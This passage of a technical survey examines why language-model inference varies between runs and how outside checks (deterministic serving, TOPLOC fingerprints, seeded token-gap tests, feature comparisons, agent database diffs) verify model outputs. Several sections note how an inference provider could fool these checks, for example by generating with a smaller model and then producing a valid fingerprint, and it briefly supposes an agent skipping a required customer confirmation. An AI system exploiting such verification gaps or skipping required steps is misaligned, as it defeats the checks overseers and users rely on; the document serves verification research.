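A chip can also perform operations in the wrong order, or stop too early, without making an arithmetic mistake. Tanaka and colleagues add small circuits that check whether certain events occur in the expected order. In simulations of four designs, including one for a neural-network operation, the circuits quickly detected 48–100% of the failures caused by faults in control registers and control inputs. Most versions with the highest detection rates increased the chip's area by about 10% or less. Because the circuits compare the chip's behaviour with an expected sequence instead of with another copy, they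 can detect some input errors that triple redundancy would miss because all three copies share the input. Engineers must get this sequence from a specification or from recordings of correct runs.

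## When should two runs of the same model give identical results?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and software uses these scores to pick one. Many applications deliberately add some randomness to this choice. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same weights and prompt should always give the same text. On most servers, however, the text sometimes varies between runs, even when no chip is defective.

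### Why the order of additions matters

Computers round after each addition, so a machine that is working correctly can get different sums from the same numbers if it adds them in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

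Each entry in a language model's matrix products is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns exactly the same bits, and normal inference contains no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) therefore rejects the common assumption that the order of addition varies because GPU cores finish their work at unpredictable times.

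The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, varies in size. A large batch has enough sums to give each core its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. In the example above, one core adding from left to right gets 100. If a second core adds the two small numbers, the combined result is 101. A small batch can also make the software switch to a different hardware instruction that adds in a different order. The number of other people using the server therefore affects the rounding in the calculations behind each answer.

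A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. But each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next choice, so once the two runs choose different tokens, they continue from different texts.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this mismatch between runs did not mean that either was wrong.

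The researchers then replaced the relevant operations with batch-invariant versions, which add the terms for each request in the same order regardless of the batch. All 1,000 answers were now identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

### Answers that depend on other users

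A server violates functional consistency, the property that engineers check on accelerators, if one user's answer changes because of other users' requests. The batch should not count as relevant state, because users cannot see or control each other's requests and their answers are not supposed to depend on them. If it did count, the server would be consistent, since it gives the same results when every request repeats.

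The influence can go beyond rounding. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and these parts may have limited capacity. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that which parts process one user's token can then depend on what other users have sent.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, formally define deterministic inference. If the model, software and hardware are fixed, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random choices must receive the same logits, bit for bit, and the same tokens at every position that both runs reach. The definition doesn't require a run to finish; for accelerators, the response bound requires that. It doesn't require the logits to be right either, so a server that makes the same mistake every time is deterministic.

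### What serving systems offer

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, now have optional modes intended to give repeatable results. Qin and colleagues tested these modes on two small models, using four changes that should not affect the logits:

- putting the request in a different batch;
- splitting the prompt into different pieces for processing;
- processing a text all at once instead of generating it token by token;
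- reusing stored results from an earlier request instead of computing them again.

On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. The fourth matched in only three of the 384 comparisons between generating a text and processing it all at once. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category. The table shows the number of matching pairs on Gemma. FlashAttention 3 and Triton refer to two implementations of attention, and Vosti is the researchers' system.

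| System and mode | Different batch (of 296) | Prompt split differently (of 90) | All at once or token by token (of 384) | Stored results reused (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, default | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
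| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Vosti fixes its choice of GPU programs in advance, so neither the batch nor the stage of processing can change the order of additions. It reuses a stored result only after checking that the result came from exactly the same tokens. Qin and colleagues added a formal proof to the tests, but the proof still relies on some unverified parts, including the compiler. Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both systems' default modes.

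Deterministic modes are slower, which has limited their use. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests. When an eleventh request required determinism, the whole batch had to use slower operations, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. According to *CoRun* (2026), batch-invariant operations can reduce a server's output by up to 74%. CoRun instead pads batches to a fixed shape, because most fast operations give a token the same result at any position in a batch if the batch's shape stays the same.

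The slowdown from making runs deterministic may be shrinking. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that many fast GPU programs are already batch-invariant and that the variation comes from how the server selects among them. They fixed the few values that this selection depends on and, after tuning for each load, kept the time per output token within 4–17% of the standard systems. Existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard systems.

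Exact equality is also useful in reinforcement learning, where a server generates answers and a separate training program recomputes their probabilities. If the two programs round differently, training uses slightly wrong probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab saw one such run collapse partway through, while a run in which both programs gave identical results remained stable. Xin and colleagues report the same contrast.

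### Exact equality on different hardware

A batch-invariant mode makes checking simple, because anyone with the same set-up can repeat a request and look for any difference. Different GPU models may still add numbers in different orders. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library called RepOps that removes this difference. It computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel but always adds the terms within each entry in the same order.

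Verde uses this library to check work that a client gives to outside companies. The client sends the same job to two providers and compares hashes of the results. If these differ, a referee, who may be the client, settles the dispute:

1. Both providers send hashes of the model's weights at intervals during training. The referee finds the first interval in which they diverge.
2. The providers repeat that interval and send hashes at shorter spacing, until the referee has identified a single training step.
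3. The providers send hashes for every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation where they disagree.
4. If the providers agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes that one operation to see who is right.

With 20 sets of hashes at each stage, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest. Verde can still miss common-mode errors, and Arun and colleagues warn that providers might collude or share a source of error, such as a data centre.

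On one type of GPU, inference with an 8-billion-weight model took 98% longer with RepOps than with the standard software, not counting the second provider's work. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, while most large models use shorter number formats on many GPUs.

### Comparing activations within a tolerance

When exact equality is not possible, a verifier can recompute an answer and accept small differences. To save time, the verifier usually processes the provider's finished text all at once instead of generating it again. Most of the deterministic modes in the table failed almost completely in this comparison, so the verifier may need to accept small differences even when it uses the same hardware and software as the provider.

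Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare activations, the intermediate values inside the model. Their method works as follows:

1. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the activations from the model's last layer and keeps the 128 largest, because rounding affects large values less than small ones.
2. The provider compresses these values and their positions into a 258-byte fingerprint and sends it with the text.
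3. The verifier runs the prompt and text through its own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest activations.
4. For each of these, the verifier compares the exponent, which gives a number's rough size, with the exponent in the fingerprint. If the exponents match, it also compares the remaining digits.
5. With the 16-bit bfloat16 format, the verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the answer if the remaining digits, read as whole numbers from 0 to 127, differ by more than 10 on average or have a median difference above 8.

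In the tests across different GPUs and attention software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. There were at least 67 mismatches when the provider secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, at least 74 with other hidden instructions, and at least 125 when the provider replaced the model.

The limit of 38 therefore separated all the honest runs from all the altered ones. A limit of 20 would have rejected at least one honest run, and a limit of 70 would have let some of the taco prompts pass the exponent check. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they chose the limits after examining the errors in some of the same experiments. The gap was clear in these tests, but future runs may not all fall on the right side of it. The gap is also narrower for smaller changes. Preliminary experiments found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference,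 and slight changes to a model's weights are also hard to detect.

Activations also don't show which model generated the text. A provider could generate text with a small model, run the large model over the finished text, and send a valid fingerprint. This would still save money, because processing a finished text takes much less time than generating it.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that nevertheless used TOPLOC to check answers generated on untrusted computers. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generation, and the project could check just a random sample because the computers' operators didn't know which answers it would select.

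### Comparing token choices with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of tokens directly, even when the provider samples at random. Many systems sample by adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. The temperature controls the size of the random numbers. The seed, the random number generator's starting value, determines these numbers, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them exactly.

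Suppose the temperature is 1. The verifier computes a logit of 5.00 for token A and adds a random number, 1.20, for a total of 6.20. Token B has a logit of 5.90 and a random number of 0.28, for a total of 6.18. If the provider chose B, the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it chose a token with a total of 3.20, the gap is 3.00, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

The verifier calculates this gap at every position, using the provider's own text up to that point, so both runs have the same preceding text even after a token differs. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a limit set from trusted runs. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so most gaps were zero.

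The next table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The scores measure how well the method separates honest from altered runs when at most 1% of honest runs may be falsely flagged. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. An "8-bit cache" means the provider stored intermediate results with fewer digits than it should have.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
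|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Karvonen and colleagues emphasise a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. That score is calculated with no limit on the rate of false alarms, and it falls to 0.977 when the rate is limited to 1%. Even 1% may be too high for routine use, since a company that checks 1,000 healthy batches a day would have to investigate about ten false alarms daily.

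The researchers also tested a version that compares compressed activations. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly with four tokens and the 8-bit cache with 16. It could not detect a wrong seed, because the seed affects only the choice of tokens.

### What a wider tolerance hides

The small temperature change went undetected because the trusted runs came from several hardware setups. Switching GPU types produced an average gap of 0.02, while raising the temperature by 0.1 produced a gap that rounded to zero. When the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software, the method detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens.

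The verifier must also decide which differences to accept. A different program running the same model with the intended settings produced an average gap of 0.06. The 4-bit model's average was 0.05, not counting tokens that the verifier's settings ruled out entirely. Any limit on this average that accepted the other program would also have accepted the 4-bit model. Karvonen and colleagues left the other program out of the trusted set for their main results on this model, and they acknowledge that users may reasonably disagree about what counts as numerical noise.

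Averaging can also hide rare faults. In one test, the provider's software ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random between the two most likely candidates. The average gap did not reveal this fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the researchers counted only gaps larger than 99.99% of those in trusted runs, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several such tests in parallel because each is sensitive to different faults.

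Karvonen and colleagues also used the method to check five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, where no shared seed is needed. One provider, Groq, was close to the reference. Two others differed more, but they appeared to use an older format for presenting conversations to the model, which may explain much of the difference. The comparison showed that these providers were running something different, but not that their answers were worse.

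### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. None of the faults was in the models' weights.

The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made it worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16%. The second fault, a configuration mistake on 25 August, occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

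The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. With certain batch sizes and model settings, the compiled version returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. A December 2024 workaround for a related problem had accidentally hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround in late August.

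Comparing token choices with a reference run could probably have exposed the second and third faults. The second fault's unlikely characters and the third's loss of a token far ahead of the others would both have produced very large gaps. To expose the third, the reference run would have needed a different batch size or different hardware, since an identical run might have made the same mistake. Anthropic's test code for this fault gave correct results on CPUs. TOPLOC would probably have missed the third fault, because the fault arose after the model had computed its last layer.

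It is less certain that a verifier would have caught the routing fault. A verifier that copied the configuration of whichever server had answered would have found no difference. One that used the intended configuration might have found a difference, but Anthropic does not explain how the long-prompt servers changed the answers. At the initial rate of 0.8%, a random sample of 100 requests had a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request, and a sample of 500 had a 98% chance. The verifier would also have had to check each request individually, because averaging over the sample could have hidden the few that were affected.

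The faults were hard to notice without such a comparison. Anthropic relied on benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups of users, but the benchmarks didn't show the problem because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler fault changed when engineers turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

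Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens and said that it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Engineers could also have checked for the compiler fault without a separate reference, by running the same prompt in batches of different sizes and comparing the token scores. If the system was batch-invariant, any mismatch would have been suspicious. Otherwise, they would have needed to allow for rounding differences, but losing the most likely token can produce a much larger gap.

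## What is the state of a learned system, and can two copies be compared by it?

The hardware checks compare two runs of a circuit using a short list of registers whose purpose the designers know. The operator of a language model can read every number the model stores, but has no similar short list of numbers with known purposes.

### What corresponds to registers in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Processing one token is the natural counterpart of an instruction or action. The result depends on the weights, the text so far and, if the software samples at random, the seed. The software also stores attention values, which are intermediate results for earlier tokens that the model reuses at every step. Each step adds values for the new token and leaves the older ones unchanged, much as a correct instruction changes only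 its output location.

| What a hardware check uses | Counterpart in a transformer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate actions | Processing one token | Nothing |
| A way to idle | The pause between two tokens | Nothing |
| Readable state | Weights, stored attention values, text so far, random seed | A list of the parts that matter |
| Registers with a known meaning | Individual stored numbers | The meaning of most of them |
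| A partner for every location | The same position in an identical copy | Partners in a copy with different training |
| Known harmless differences | Small rounding differences | A rule for all other differences |

Access is not the problem, because an engineer can copy all of a model's numbers exactly at any step.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues formally define the relevant state of an accelerator as a smallest set of stored values such that two idle accelerators that agree on those values, and then receive the same inputs, always give the same outputs. In their scaling example, the set contains only the Factor and Bypass registers. Many different input histories leave the same numbers in those registers, so a model checker can compare runs with very different pasts.

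The same definition is useless for a transformer because almost everything counts as relevant. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely has different internal values for any two different inputs, if rounding is ignored, and adds that trained models seem to come close to this in practice. Two different conversations will therefore almost never put a model in the same state, so a check that compares only runs in equal states can compare only exact repetitions.

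Comparing anything else requires a coarser description of the state that keeps what should affect the answer and leaves out the rest. A processor's architecture provides this description. Nobody writes one for a trained model, because training sets the weights without assigning them meanings.

### Exact copies and different copies

Two copies with the same weights, input text and seed will produce the same output if the software adds numbers in the same order. A mismatch therefore reveals a fault in execution, such as a damaged GPU or a compiler error. Comparing the copies cannot detect faults in what the model has learned, because both copies share them.

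To expose that kind of fault, the copies have to differ in some way, just as the two multiplications in a QED test differ in what ran before them. An engineer can change the context, for example by adding a paragraph to the prompt. Each number in one run still has an obvious counterpart in the other, since layer 7 corresponds to layer 7. But most of the values change, and many of them should, because the input is different. The instruction set guarantees that an ADD depends on earlier instructions only through its inputs, but there is no such specification for which parts of a model's state an extra paragraph may affect.

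The engineer can instead compare two models that started training from different random weights. In that case, even the partners are unknown.

### Three networks with the same output

A very small example shows why. Let relu(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A has two hidden units, relu(x) and relu(−x), and Network B has relu(−x) and relu(4x). They combine these values into one output:

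A(x) = 2 relu(x) + 3 relu(−x)

B(x) = 3 relu(−x) + 0.5 relu(4x)

For x = 1, Network A's hidden state is (1, 0) and Network B's is (0, 4), and both networks output 2. The networks give the same output for every x, but a register-style comparison of their hidden states would report an error.

In this case, swapping B's units and dividing the one that holds 4 by 4 gives A's hidden state. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that in networks of this type, reordering the hidden units never changes the output, and neither does scaling a unit up if its output weight shrinks by the same factor. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits.

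Reordering and rescaling are not always enough. Consider a Network C:

C(x) = 5 relu(x) + 3 relu(10 − x) − 30

| Input | Hidden state of A | Hidden state of B | Hidden state of C | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 8) | (2, 8) | 4 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 4) | (1, 9) | 2 |
| −1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 11) | 3 |

No unit in C behaves like A's second unit, which stays at 0 for every positive input. For inputs up to 10, that unit's value can still be computed by adding the values of C's two units and subtracting 10. The rule fails above 10. At x = 12, A outputs 24 and C outputs 30, so an engineer who had tested only inputs up to 10 would wrongly conclude that the networks were equivalent.

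### Matching neurons between models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared the neurons (individual units) of five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model.

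Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in a second model and subtracted its highest correlation after a random mixing of the second model's neurons. They counted the neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. By this standard, 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.71% after 300,000. This percentage depends heavily on the cutoff. At 300,000 steps, a cutoff of 0.4 gave 11.33% and a cutoff of 0.6 gave 2.41%.

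The few universal neurons may matter more than their number suggests. When Nandan and colleagues set all of them to zero, the models' predictions changed substantially, but setting the other neurons to zero, about 94% of the total, changed the predictions little. The second result is surprising enough to need confirmation in larger models.

Even a highly correlated neuron is a poor substitute for a duplicate register, because a QED comparison requires two values to be equal, or at least to agree within a known tolerance. Correlation describes how two neurons behave over millions of tokens and doesn't establish that they should have the same value on a particular token. If the correlation is 0.8, one neuron leaves 36% of the other's variance unexplained.

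Models that descend from a common parent are more promising to compare because they start with the same neurons in the same order. Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints of the same training run, and more than 90% did in the last two layers. The neurons in two versions of one model may therefore still be matched usefully for some time, although further training is meant to change some of the values.

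### Comparing whole layers

Researchers can also score how similar two whole layers are instead of pairing neurons. Canonical correlation, for example, finds weighted combinations of units in each network that rise and fall together. By this measure, the hidden layers of A and C would be equivalent on the inputs in the table, because each unit in A can be reproduced by a weighted combination of units in C.

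Such a measure can miss errors because of the same flexibility that lets it recognise equivalent networks. Suppose a fault swaps the two hidden values in Network A before the output weights apply. For x = 1, the hidden state becomes (0, 1), and the output is 3 instead of 2. A measure that ignores the order of units still gives the faulty layer a perfect score, since it contains the same values as the healthy one. These measures also produce one score for a large set of inputs, while an error check must judge a single run.

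### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is another possible basis for comparing two networks. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm for a task and tests whether some part of the network plays the role of each variable in the algorithm. If two networks both compute the same intermediate variable, an engineer could compare its values even if the networks encode it differently.

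One task used for this takes two pairs of items as input. The answer is "true" if both pairs contain equal items or both contain unequal ones. A natural algorithm computes whether the left pair's items are equal, then whether the right pair's are, and finally compares the two results.

The test is an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as running a model on one input while fixing some variables to the values they would have on another. It works as follows here:

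1. The researcher runs the network on a base input in which both pairs are equal, so the answer is "true".
2. The researcher runs it on a source input in which the left pair is unequal.
3. The researcher repeats the base run, but replaces the activations thought to encode "left pair equal" with those from the source run.
4. According to the algorithm, the left result is now "unequal" and the right one is still "equal", so the answer should change to "false".

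Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

The relevant activations may be spread over many neurons, as in Network C. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that searches for them by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, and found an alignment with 100% accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied an extended version to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, on a task about prices. The researchers proposed four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. Because all four give the same correct outputs,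 the researchers had to swap internal values to tell them apart.

The strength of a high score as evidence depends on the alignment map, the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, it can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is that the network never loses information about its input, so the map can recover the input from the activations and compute any variable the algorithm uses.

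They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one experiment, models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task.

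A flexible map reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage of training. An engineer comparing two copies with such a map could find that a trained model and one with random weights contain the same variable.

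Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. However, their experiments measured accuracy on examples held back from training, so the problem is not purely theoretical.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result. With linear maps, accuracy on the sentence task approached 100% only in the fully trained model. The restriction is reasonable only if models store information linearly, and researchers disagree about how far this is true. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that models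 store some concepts non-linearly. For error detection, using linear maps means assuming that the faults of interest will show up in a linear readout.

Each algorithm also covers a single task, and somebody has to propose it. A processor's list of registers serves for every program.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate variables without requiring a proposed algorithm. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many have a recognisable meaning. Paulo and Belrose describe one that responds to adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes".

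If features were the model's true variables, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this with autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back. For each type of vector, they found the best one-to-one pairing of features between two autoencoders, judged by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared only if both of its vectors were paired with the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

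On Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features per dictionary, 42% of features were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, 30% were shared. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary still appeared in no other. Many of these unmatched features had a clear interpretation. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another dictionary responded to fragments of words.

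*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that its autoencoders gave robust results across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that such earlier work used smaller dictionaries and a different type of autoencoder, and both increase the overlap in their own tests.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a more favourable result. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Most features recurred in nearly every run, or, in a smaller group, in almost none. This figure can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's because the 2026 study used a different model, a different dictionary size and a looser standard for a match.

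Removing unstable features also had a much smaller effect on the model's predictions than removing stable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, to account for stable features being active more than twice as often. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned surface details, such as fragments of words, while stable features more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings.

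Unstable features did not recur individually, but as a group they occupied nearly the same region of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Similarly, two surveyors measuring the same floor can choose different axes and get different coordinates for the same point. An engineer could compare the region as a whole, or build a dictionary from stable features only. Gerasimov and colleagues built such dictionaries, and after brief further training these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

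### A readout in words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes another candidate for a readable state. Its Jacobian lens, or J-lens, assigns a direction in the model's activations to every token in the model's vocabulary. The direction for "France", for instance, is the one that most increases the model's tendency to output "France" now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. The J-space is the set of activations that a small number of these directions can express. At most about 25 directions are meaningfully active at once.

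The readout can reveal steps the model does not write down. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Midway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. If the lens had shown "six" and then "four" in a second copy of the model, an engineer could have inferred that this copy had multiplied 3 by 2 instead of squaring 3, even though both copies wrote the same sentence.

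Swapping experiments showed that the model uses these directions. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced the internal representation of its choice with that of another item. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and gave both the same strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Swapping pure J-lens directions did so in 88%.

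The J-lens also addresses the pairing problem. Each direction belongs to a token, so if two models share a vocabulary, the direction for "nine" in one can be matched with the direction for "nine" in the other, regardless of how their neurons are ordered. The researchers used this to compare a model before and after its final training. The later version showed reactions such as empathy and safety concerns while it was still reading the user's message. Such differences came from training, not from an error in either copy, so someone would still need to judge whether a mismatch in the readout was an error.

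### What matching features would guarantee

Features may still be usable as state despite their instability, since hardware checks also work without a uniquely correct description of state. Lonsing and colleagues' framework allows any pairing of registers as long as it stays fixed. When there are several smallest sets of relevant registers, Chattopadhyay and colleagues' method picks one. An engineer comparing two closely related models could likewise choose one dictionary and use it for both.

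A more serious difference is that a match in features guarantees less than a match in registers. If two correct accelerators agree on their relevant registers and receive the same inputs, they must give the same outputs. Two copies of a model could agree on every listed feature and still give different answers, because features describe only part of the activations and the copies may differ in the rest. An autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, and the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a model's activations.

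The J-space leaves out much of what a model does. According to Anthropic's summary, it is not involved in fluent speech, grammar or the recall of simple facts, and Claude still interacted normally when the researchers blocked it. In one test, the model continued a story in the past tense without "past" appearing in the readout, so a fault in how the model chose tenses might not show up in the readout either. The lens, which its developers call an imperfect tool, also covers only concepts that fit in a single token and gives mostly unreadable results in the first third of the layers.

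A failed QED comparison proves a fault, because a correct processor never fails one. A mismatch between two models' features is harder to interpret, because the models can differ in many features and both be right. For instance, one may have used a different example to reach the same conclusion. Without a rule for identifying harmless differences, an engineer can use a feature comparison to decide where to look, but not to conclude that something is wrong.

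### Agents and the databases they change

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by editing files or changing orders in a shop's database. Its internal state is as hard to interpret as any other model's, but the files and databases it changes have named entries with known meanings. An order number in one copy of a database corresponds to the same order number in another. An engineer can therefore run the agent separately on two identical copies of a database and list every difference between them afterward.

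*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents by comparing databases in this way, but it compares the final database with a correct one, not with the result of a second run. The agent plays a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer simulated by another language model, follows a written policy, and uses tools that read or change the database. The shop's database contains 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

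In one of the 115 shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The customer also wants to know how much each option would save. A run passes if two conditions hold:

- The final database is identical to the one that results from returning the bottle and refunding the right credit card.
- The agent's messages contain the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

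The agent can ask questions in any order and look up anything without changing the database, so two very different conversations can lead to the same final state. This partly solves the problem of harmless differences.

The comparison works only because the test's designers gave each task a single correct outcome. If the instructions do not specify a payment method, the simulated customer may choose a credit card in one run and another method in the next. The databases then differ even though the agent did what the customer asked both times. The customer's replies are inputs to the agent, so the two runs received different inputs.

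Identical inputs can also lead to different end states that are both acceptable. Suppose a customer asks for any morning flight under $200, and two flights qualify. One run books the 8:00 flight and the other books the 9:30. Every database entry has a clear meaning and a clear counterpart in the other run's database, but the difference between the bookings does not show that either run made an error.

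Yao and colleagues removed such cases by hand. They wrote an instruction, watched an agent attempt the task, and revised the wording until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined those that rarely or never succeeded. Even so, four of the 40 failed GPT-4o runs they studied resulted from typing errors or ambiguity in the instructions, which they then fixed.

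A matching database does not prove that the agent behaved correctly either. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state as one that asks. Yao and colleagues therefore say that a pass may be necessary for success but is not sufficient.

An agent's consistency can be measured as the chance that it passes a task on every one of several attempts. In a 2024 test on shop tasks, GPT-4o, the best model tested, passed about 61% of single attempts but passed fewer than 25% of the tasks on all of eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of passing, it would have passed only about 2% of the tasks all eight times. The agent therefore succeeded reliably on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others.

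Later tests still compare final databases. *Counsel* (2026) uses the same 115 shop tasks, and a newer benchmark described in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) requires an exact match on up to 1,000 tasks. A successor to τ-bench includes technical-support tasks, and *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer in these tasks can also use tools. Two final states may then differ because of the customer's actions as well as the agent's.

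AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate nine simulated apps, uses a less rigid method. According to *When Interfaces Speak*, it runs tests on the final state to check that the agent completed the task and made no unintended changes. Such tests can accept either the 8:00 or the 9:30 flight and still reject a run that also cancels the customer's hotel. But someone has to write them for each task, which amounts to writing the kind of specification that processor designers can avoid by using duplicated execution.

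## Which consistency properties can be checked on a model's answers?

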